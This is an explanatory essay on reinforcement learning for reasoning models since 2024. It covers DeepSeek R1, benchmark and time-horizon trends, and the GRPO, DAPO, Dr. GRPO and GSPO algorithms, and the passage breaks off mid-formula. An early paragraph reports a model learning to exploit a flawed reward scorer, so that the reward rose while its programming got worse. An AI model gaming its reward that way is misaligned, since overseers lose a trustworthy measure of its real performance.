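# Reinforcement learning for reasoning models since 2024: how high the early returns were and how long they may last

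## What is reasoning training, and why might its early returns be high?

Reasoning training improves a language model that has already learned to write. Developers give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, let it write a long attempt at each, and adjust it to make the kinds of attempts that led to right answers more likely. OpenAI drew public attention to the method in September 2024 with its o1 model. Other developers followed within months, and scores in mathematics, programming and science rose quickly. People who forecast AI progress disagree about whether this rise reflects a lasting improvement in how developers build these systems or the easy early gains of a new method, with slower progress to follow.

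A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that reads text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining is the first stage of its training and was for a long time by far the largest. Developers have the model predict tokens across an enormous body of text and adjust its numbers slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained V3, its main model of December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. For years most progress came from doing more pretraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the growth in pretraining between OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-4 at a factor of a million.

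Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. A freshly pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions, so developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Then they usually apply reinforcement learning: the model produces an output, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Before o1, the score typically came from a second model trained to imitate human preferences. Such a scorer is fine for tone and helpfulness, but it makes mistakes, and a model trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit them. In *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that the reward from their own helpfulness scorer kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

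Reasoning training replaces the scorer with a verifiable reward. A program compares the final answer with a known result, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The check has to be fast because training repeats it so many times. A computer can match a number against an answer key almost instantly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, contrasts this with a robot arm loading a dishwasher, where one attempt can take minutes and yields a single piece of feedback.

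The other ingredient is the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Each token takes a roughly fixed amount of computation, so a longer chain means more inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer a question. Researchers knew well before 2024 that asking a model to work step by step improved its answers. But according to Epoch AI, models like the original GPT-4 gained less and less from each extra stretch of working. Reasoning training produces models that can use a long chain effectively.

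### One problem, one training step

Guo and colleagues print in full a contest problem about a series of right-angled triangles. The first has a short side of length 1, the second a short side of length 3, the third a short side of length 5, and so on through the odd numbers. The other short sides can have any lengths that add up to 17, and they are chosen to make the total length of the hypotenuses as small as possible. The task is to find the only number of triangles for which this smallest total is a whole number.

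The answer is 12. Laid end to end, the hypotenuses of n triangles form a path that goes 17 across and n² up. The shortest such path is a straight line, and its length is a whole number only when n is 12, which gives 145. DeepSeek printed the problem as an example of its fine-tuning data, but it also suits reinforcement learning, which needs problems that are hard to solve and have a single number as the answer.

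In each step of DeepSeek's training, the model attempted 32 problems and wrote 16 rollouts, or complete attempts, for each. Suppose four of the 16 rollouts on the triangle problem end in 12. Others end in 11 or 17, and one runs to the length limit of 32,768 tokens. A program gives each rollout a 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and a 0 if it does not. (A second reward, for correct formatting, can be ignored here.) The program does not check the working, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

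The average accuracy reward for the group is a quarter. The four successes are above it and the twelve failures below, so the update slightly raises the probability of the tokens in the successes and slightly lowers it for those in the failures. Nobody shows the model a solution. If all sixteen rollouts had failed, none would have beaten the average, and the model would have learned nothing from the problem about getting the answer right. The method therefore depends on a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes, and Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* attributes most of the difficulty to getting a good, cheap base model.

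DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Over that training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Checking its work evidently helped the model reach right answers, so the training strengthened the habit without anyone asking for it. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from longer reasoning and how much from better reasoning, because accuracy and length jumped together when DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200.

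### From o1 to R1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, solved 12% of the AIME problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Two graphs in the announcement excited the industry as much as the scores did. One showed accuracy rising with the amount of reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising with the time the finished model spent thinking. Both had logarithmic horizontal axes, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the compute again.

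OpenAI did not publish its training method. According to Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, outsiders had only "potentially misleading blog posts" to work from. Then, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, with a paper on its training and weights that anyone could download. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for the December version of o1. DeepSeek had trained it in more steps than R1-Zero, whose chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The company started from a few thousand readable examples and alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The core was still the loop described above, which was simple enough to copy. Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reported that by September 2025 other researchers were applying it to existing models and trying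 to extend it beyond mathematics and code.

The training was also very cheap. Epoch AI had guessed that turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million, but DeepSeek later published a figure of $294,000, at $2 per chip-hour, of which R1-Zero took $202,000. Epoch AI estimated that V3's pretraining cost about $5.3 million at the same hourly price, so the R1-Zero training, which multiplied the AIME score by five, cost around 4% as much. These figures cover only the final runs. They exclude salaries and earlier experiments, on which a company developing a method for the first time will have spent a good deal more.

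### Three reasons a young method might pay well

Such a large gain from so little spending suggests that many easy improvements were available when reasoning training began, and that developers have been using them up since. This explanation combines three hypotheses that people often state as one, and each implies a different way for the gains to end.

One explanation for high early returns is that nobody had worked seriously on the method at scale, so large, obvious ideas for improving it were still available. The largest may have been the idea of rewarding only correct answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that, on the benchmarks it examined, reasoning models brought about the same gain as a tenfold increase in compute, with a range from no gain to the equivalent of a hundredfold increase. The R1 paper also lists problems still to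 be fixed. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, though its developers thought a training environment for tools would not be hard to build. They had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. The model also used too many tokens on simple questions.

If the early gains came mainly from easy ideas, progress should slow gradually, with no fixed budget or date at which it ends, because each further improvement takes more research than the one before. Progress could continue even if RL compute stayed flat, and a new discovery could make more easy improvements possible. Evidence for this explanation would be newer training recipes beating older ones on the same model with the same compute.

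The underfunding version is about how developers divide their money. A sensible developer shifts spending between pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) until the last dollar in each buys the same improvement. In 2024, spending on RL was probably far below that point. While developers correct this, RL compute can grow much faster than their budgets, and models improve faster than they otherwise would. This catch-up scaling has a fairly definite end. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the level of total training compute soon, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. The underfunding version therefore predicts slower growth from that point. One could test this version directly by moving money from pretraining to RL within a fixed total budget, which should give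 a better model until RL reaches its best share.

The small-base version does not require any misallocation. It assumes only that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about the same amount to a score. Going from $100,000 to $1 million then raises the score as much as going from $100 million to $1 billion, though the first step costs $900,000 and the second $900 million. By DeepSeek's own figures, a tenfold increase in R1's reinforcement learning and fine-tuning would have raised the combined cost, including pretraining, from $5.6 million to about $8.2 million. Another tenfold increase would have raised it to about $35 million. On this account, each tenfold step helps as much as the last but costs ten times as much, until developers can no longer pay for the next one or find the chips for it. Gains per dollar fall from the beginning, even while gains per year are large.

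Underfunding and a small base are easy to confuse because both stop helping at around the time reinforcement learning becomes a large part of training costs. All three explanations are probably true to some degree. Epoch AI focused on compute but said that new data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress up to then, in which case a slowdown in compute growth would matter less.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known statement of the hypothesis in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, nine days after R1's release. He wrote that companies everywhere were still spending so little on the reinforcement learning stage that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was "enough to get huge gains". He called the moment a "crossover point", at which a powerful new method was early on its scaling curve and could improve fast. Developers were already working to raise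 the spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. He thought that several companies could make good reasoning models for a while if they started from a strong pretrained model, but that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone moved up the curve.

This is mostly the small-base version, with some underfunding mixed in. Amodei treats new ideas separately, as "compute multipliers" that make training cheaper, often by a factor of 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10. His view is worth considering because he had seen Anthropic's own training runs. But he was also a competitor of DeepSeek, and was arguing that R1 was less of an innovation than the newspapers thought and that export controls on chips should stay. Epoch AI pointed out that it is unclear whether his dollar figures described an actual model or were just an illustration. Still, the cost that DeepSeek later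 disclosed for R1 falls between those figures.

### Why the returns parameter depends on the answer

Economists and forecasters summarise the productivity of AI research with the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models what happens once AI systems do all the research. In that model, progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and gradually slows if r is below 1.

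One-time gains from reasoning training could inflate estimates of r based on the years since 2024, the most recent period and the one most like what comes next. Suppose that over such a period software efficiency doubled three times while cumulative research input doubled twice. Then r is 1.5, well above the threshold of 1 for accelerating progress. But if one of those three doublings came from a gain that reasoning training could produce only once, the value to use in forecasts is 1, exactly at the threshold.

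The source of the early gains also affects estimates of r. Gains from easy ideas do come from research, so an estimate that includes them is right about the past but too high for the future. Gains from catching up on a neglected input, or from a cheap tenfold increase in compute, come much more from spending. An estimator who counts only pretraining compute will mistake the effect of that spending for better software and overestimate r even for the years measured.

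## How much faster has AI improved since reasoning models arrived?

AI has improved about twice as fast since reasoning models appeared, at least in mathematics and programming. The most careful test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which followed four measures of progress up to April 2026. The first was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The ECI's units are arbitrary, but for scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The second was the time horizon, used by the nonprofit evaluator METR, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Epoch AI built the other two measures, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

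A flexible curve will always fit past data at least as well as a straight line, so Epoch AI judged curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, checked their predictions mainly against the following six months, then added a data point and repeated this. The curves ranged from one straight line, meaning no acceleration, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted best on the ECI, the mathematics index and the logarithm of the time horizon. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as steeply.

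This is better evidence that progress sped up than of how it sped up. On any single measure, several smoothly accelerating curves also fit the data well. Two straight lines imply steady progress at the new rate, while an exponential or a hyperbola implies that progress will keep getting faster. The data cannot yet rule out either of those curves.

### The jump and the slope

A one-time jump leaves models better than they would have been, but they then improve no faster than before. A faster rate of improvement needs something to sustain it, such as a supply of new ideas or RL compute that keeps growing quickly. If that runs out, progress should slow towards its old rate, though models keep the gains they have made.

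Epoch AI has since extended the ECI series to August 2026, which makes it possible to estimate both the initial jump and the faster improvement that followed. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. On the day the first o1 models came out, the trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models at 132.6. The jump was therefore a little under 5 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 the reasoning line had reached 162, while the old line would have reached about 144 if it had continued. About a quarter of that 18-point gap comes from the jump, and the rest comes from the faster rate of improvement, which is the part that could fade.

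DeepSeek's models show the jump more cleanly: V3 scores 133.1, and R1, its reasoning version, which followed less than a month later, scores 139.7.

The record ECI score rose 13.4 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The annual rate was almost the same in both periods, with no sign so far of the slowdown that some forecasters expected. No model in the series had beaten Fable 5 by mid-August, but earlier records also stood for two or three months.

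Reasoning training may not explain the whole slope, however. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the steeper line also reflects anything else that improved in that period, such as pretraining. Log-perplexity, a base model's average error in predicting unseen text, tracks pretraining more directly.

### Time horizons

To measure a model's time horizon, METR first records how long human experts take to complete each task in a set of software tasks. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time the experts took. The time horizon is the expert time at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

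*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January 2026 with a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

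The choice of tasks accounts for some of this. With METR's older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. GPT-5's horizon, for example, rose from 138 to 214 minutes.

The table compares the two measures for some well-known models. All the horizons but the last are METR's January figures, which predate a small correction to its method. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

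| Model | Release | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | about 12 hours |

Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model succeeded at nearly every task in the set and few were long enough to test it. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because as of January METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this set.

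METR responded in November 2026 with an update that added much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the length of tasks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete at about a human work week, and the doubling time for task length at 3.6 months.

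The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts. If METR did, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured.

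### Outside mathematics and code

The three measures that accelerated all lean towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. WeirdML V2 did not accelerate, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. It is also a coding benchmark, so the results do not divide simply between code and everything else. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML differs because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. If so, the gains carry over less well to neighbouring tasks than one would expect from the ECI. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change of slope.

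METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models' abilities are uneven, but they give little evidence about whether judgment is improving faster than it did before 2024. Measuring that would require giving older models the same tests.

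Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader criticism using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The models' ECI scores imply 80% horizons (the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time) that are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict.

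That is a good reason not to read benchmark horizons as forecasts of what AI can do in an office, but it is weaker evidence against the acceleration itself. Naam's benchmark figures are converted from the ECI, so the conversion may explain some of the gap, and a few months of 2026 cannot show what changed in 2024. METR reports similar exponential trends in other domains, though the horizons there start from different levels.

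### Could the measures have created the speed-up?

The ECI and the time horizon agree, but the same flaw could affect both. The ECI estimates ability from benchmark scores, and the benchmarks changed at about the same time as the models. Many of those released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, because these were good at distinguishing the newest models. An index that gives more weight to such tests will show larger gains for models trained to do well on them.

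METR's tasks could produce a similar effect because the set includes both very short tasks and much longer ones. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 95% to 98%, its success rate rises by 3 percentage points on a one-step task, but from 36% to 67% on a task of twenty independent steps. Steady improvement could therefore look like acceleration once models reach the longer tasks.

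The mathematics index is only a partial check on this, because it also relies largely on hard, recent tests. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 offer a better check. They share a pretrained model, and the 90% confidence intervals of their ECI scores do not overlap. A distorted scale could exaggerate the gap between them but is unlikely to have created it. Distortion could more easily affect the ratio of 14 points a year to 6, because comparing those rates assumes that a point represents the same amount of improvement at 160 as at 130.

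### Did the speed-up begin before o1?

An earlier analysis from Epoch AI dated the acceleration to 8 April 2024, five months before o1 was released. It fitted two connected lines to the record ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025, and found growth of 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it. If progress did speed up in April, reasoning models cannot have started it.

The early date may result from the method. The two lines have to meet, so they cannot represent a jump, and when scores do jump, the closest fit is often a bend some time earlier. For example, Epoch AI's newer lines, which are separate, cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards, although the reasoning line contains no model from before September. The early date is also very uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. For METR's time horizons, Epoch AI found a break in October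 2024, just after the first o1 models.

The scores of non-reasoning models provide better support for an early start. In the year after GPT-4, their highest score rose only from 126.2 to 126.5, set by Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the next year it rose 11 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a flat year with one nearly as fast as the reasoning trend. The first year may look flat partly because the series starts at GPT-4, which was far ahead of its rivals and whose score is uncertain by several points. Some of the later models may also have been trained with reinforcement learning on code without learning to write long chains of thought. Even so, progress was probably speeding up for other reasons in 2024, so comparing 14 points a year with 6 gives reasoning training too much credit.

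### Different companies, different dates

In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointed out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Epoch AI's scores support this. OpenAI's best score rose only 3 points between GPT-4 and August 2024, jumped by more than 7 with o1-mini, and then rose by about 16 a year. Anthropic sped up later, with its best score rising about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to September 2025 and about 22 a year from then until June 2026.

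METR examined this later speed-up in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration is probably due to AI systems doing AI research. nostalgebraist asks why the cause could not simply be Anthropic adopting large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

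The timing does not fit nostalgebraist's explanation perfectly. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025 and raised the company's best score by 7.5 points, well before the slope steepened. The explanation works only if Anthropic adopted reasoning training early in 2025 and waited until later that year to expand it greatly. If so, some of Anthropic's recent pace comes from catch-up scaling, and forecasters who attribute all of it to AI systems speeding up their own development will expect it to last longer than it will.

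## How does the training algorithm work, and how has it been refined?

If reasoning training caused much of the speed-up, better training algorithms may be part of the reason. Developers of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) have described their algorithms in detail. Most are based on one that OpenAI published in 2017 for simulated robots and video games, and later versions usually change only a term or two of its formula.

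### The policy gradient and PPO

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to raise the average reward of its rollouts. If p(y) is the probability that the model writes rollout y, and R(y) is the reward for it, the average reward is

J = Σ p(y) R(y)

where the sum covers every possible rollout. There are far too many rollouts to add up, and the program that checks answers returns a score without any indication of how to change the model. The policy gradient, on which all the methods below rely, solves both problems with a rule from calculus: the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p. Applying the rule gives

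∇J = Σ p(y) R(y) ∇log p(y)

which is again an average over the model's own rollouts. A developer can therefore estimate it from a sample, by generating some rollouts and shifting the model's weights to make each one more likely in proportion to its reward. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so log p(y) is a sum over tokens, and the reward multiplies every term of that sum equally.

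This estimate is very noisy. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise. It leaves the estimate's average unchanged because probabilities sum to 1, so ∇log p averages to zero. The difference between the reward and the baseline is called the advantage, A. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that, under suitable conditions, the baseline that leaves the least noise is the expected reward. For a right-or-wrong task, this is the model's chance of success. If the model solves a problem nine times in ten, a success has an advantage of 0.1 and a failure has an advantage of −0.9.

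Rollouts are expensive to generate, so developers want to make several updates from each batch. After the first update, however, the batch comes from an older version of the model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that repeated updates on the same data often changed the model destructively. Their algorithm, PPO, keeps track of a ratio for each token:

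ρ = new probability ÷ old probability

It then follows the gradient of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" means that any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε counts as the nearest end of the range. A common choice for ε is 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage, the expression stops rising once ρ passes 1.2, and the token has no further effect on the update. With a negative advantage, the same happens once ρ falls below 0.8. Taking the minimum means that a token still counts if an update has moved its probability in the wrong direction, so later updates can correct the mistake.

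Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was −0.39 without clipping and 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2.

PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that learns to predict the final reward from what has happened so far. This is awkward for language models because the value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of extra memory and computation. It also has to make a prediction at every token, although the reward normally arrives only after the last one.

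### GRPO and a worked example

DeepSeek removed the value model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates a group of rollouts on the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline:

A = (R − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. For a group of G rollouts, in which rollout i has Lᵢ tokens, GRPO maximises

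J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ )

The original version also subtracted a penalty, the KL term, for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose the model writes eight rollouts on a problem and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages total +3.46 for the correct rollouts and −3.46 for the wrong ones. The triangle problem, with four successes in sixteen, gives the same two advantages because they depend only on the success rate.

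Suppose the model gave the token "check" a probability of 0.10 in a correct rollout. Before the first update ρ is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect. Updates on the same batch then raise the token's probability, and ρ rises with it. When the probability reaches 0.12, clipping removes the token from the calculation. In a wrong rollout, a token that also started at 0.10 is removed when its probability falls to 0.08. The model then generates a new batch, the current probabilities become the "old" ones, and the process repeats.

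GRPO's main advantage over PPO is that it needs less compute. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that standard PPO performed about as well in small reasoning experiments. DeepSeek's results also suggest that the algorithm alone explains little of the improvement in reasoning scores. In 2024, GRPO raised a model with 7 billion parameters from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. A year later, the same algorithm raised R1-Zero's AIME score fivefold. By then, DeepSeek had moved to a much larger pretrained model, replaced a learned scorer with verifiable rewards, and raised the length limit from 1,024 tokens to at least 32,768.

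### Problems that give no signal

If every rollout in a group fails, or every one succeeds, every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, even though generating the rollouts used compute.

If a model solves a problem with probability q, a group of G rollouts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G. With eight rollouts, this probability is 90% when q is 0.25, 57% when q is 0.9, and 8% when q is 0.99. The model therefore learns less from a fixed set of problems as it improves. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of problems with only correct rollouts kept growing during a training run.

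Larger groups help, but inefficiently. For a problem that the model solves 99% of the time, going from 8 rollouts to 64 raises the chance of a mixed group from 8% to 47% but takes eight times the computation. Using harder problems is a better solution for as long as developers can find them.

### DAPO: more variety and fewer wasted problems

Yu and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model from Alibaba, with plain GRPO, and it scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same starting model. Yu and colleagues suspected that the R1 paper had left out important details, and they developed their own fixes.

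One fault was that rollouts on the same problem became nearly identical early in training, which left little to compare. Yu and colleagues traced this to the clipping. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 90% can rise to 100%, but a token at 1% can reach only 1.2% before it drops out of the update, so unusual but helpful steps spread slowly. Asymmetric clipping addresses this by raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and keeping the lower one at 0.2. A token that rose by the maximum in every batch would need 22 batches to get from 1% to 50% under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

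Dynamic sampling discards every group of answers that are all correct or all wrong, because these give no training signal, and generates more until the batch is full of mixed groups. The extra rollouts did not noticeably lengthen training, because the model needed fewer steps.

They also changed how training handles very long rollouts. Their baseline penalized any rollout that reached the length limit, even if its reasoning was sound. They first ignored such rollouts, then introduced a penalty that grows gradually near the limit. To avoid errors in checking answers, they rewrote the problems so that every answer was a whole number. For example, they changed a problem with the answer 11 − 2√6 so that the answer became 11 + 2 + 6.

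DAPO added its algorithmic changes one at a time. Ignoring overlong rollouts raised the score from 30% to 36%, asymmetric clipping to 38%, the gradual penalty to 41%, counting all tokens equally to 42%, and dynamic sampling to 50%. Of the 20 points gained, 17 only matched the score of DeepSeek's own run, which DAPO beat by 3 points with half as many training steps. Gains from published fixes can therefore overstate progress at the leading companies, which may have made the same fixes privately.

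Dynamic sampling also has a weakness on very hard problems. A group of fixed size will usually contain no successes, so the system discards it. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that this concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty, and proposes varying the number of rollouts from problem to problem instead.

### Dr. GRPO: two divisions too many

In the same month as DAPO, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified two biases in the GRPO formula itself.

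One bias comes from dividing by the length of the rollout. A wrong rollout with an advantage of −0.58 spreads that penalty over all its tokens, so each token of a 10,000-token failure gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 1,000-token failure. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it favours short correct answers over long ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found the same bias in a separate analysis.

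Liu and colleagues argue that this bias may have caused some of the growth in R1-Zero's responses, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to reason more deeply. In their experiments, GRPO kept lengthening the responses even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. They found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not contain it. This mismatch between formula and code predates GRPO, and they suspect that it came from pretraining, where programmers divide by a fixed length to keep the calculation numerically stable.

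The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when a problem is very easy or very hard, so the division gives those problems more weight. For example, if the model solves one problem in one rollout out of eight and another in four out of eight, the sum of the absolute advantages on the harder problem is 44% of the sum on the easier one without the division, and 66% with it.

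Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", deletes both divisions. In tests by Liu and colleagues, accuracy stayed about the same and wrong answers became much shorter. They also used it to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 16.7% to 43.3% in 27 hours on eight graphics processors.

The length correction has held up well, and DAPO fixes much the same fault by counting all tokens equally. It is less clear that the difficulty weighting was a fault. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated training on 6,000 problems and found that GRPO made faster progress than Dr. GRPO on the hardest ones. The simulation treated each problem separately, so it cannot show whether this helps a model with new problems. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases the advantage of rare successes on hard problems, the opposite of Dr. GRPO's correction.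 The choice may not matter much. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared three ways of scaling the advantages, including GRPO's and Dr. GRPO's, and found that all performed similarly.

### GSPO and CISPO: which tokens to clip

Companies training larger models made further fixes to the algorithm. Many of these were mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Zheng, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba found in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) that one update to a 48-layer Qwen model changed about 10% of the experts it used on the same rollout. The probabilities of individual tokens then fluctuate sharply, which makes ρ an unreliable measure of how much the model has changed. Training could collapse so badly that returning to an earlier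 checkpoint and changing the settings did not rescue it.

Their algorithm, GSPO, uses a single ratio for the whole rollout:

s = (new probability of the rollout ÷ old probability of the rollout)^(1/L)

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, the whole rollout becomes 2.7 times as likely, but s is only 1.001. A few erratic tokens barely affect s. GSPO keeps or drops entire rollouts, using a narrow range for s of 0.9997 to 1.0004.

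In Alibaba's tests, GSPO dropped roughly a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet training with it improved performance more for the same compute. Zheng and colleagues published learning curves but no figure for the gain. GSPO also let Alibaba abandon a workaround that recorded which experts a rollout used and made the model reuse them. Alibaba adopted GSPO for its Qwen3 models.

GSPO's success is better established than the reason for it. Zheng and colleagues argued that GRPO misuses importance weights, the ratios that correct for rollouts from an older model, and that weighting whole rollouts fixes this. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a Qwen mixture-of-experts model with and without those weights, clipping whole rollouts in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped, so the benefit probably came from the clipping. A drawback of treating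 a rollout as a unit, according to *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026), is that it blurs the contributions of individual tokens.

The Chinese developer MiniMax described a different problem with clipping in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). Words like "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often mark a change of direction in a chain of thought. They are rare at first, so a successful rollout that contains one can raise that word's ratio sharply in the first update. MiniMax made 16 updates on each batch, and the clip excluded these words from the later ones.

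MiniMax's algorithm, CISPO, goes back to the plain policy gradient and uses ρ only as a weight, with an upper limit:

update = min(ρ, limit) × A × ∇log p

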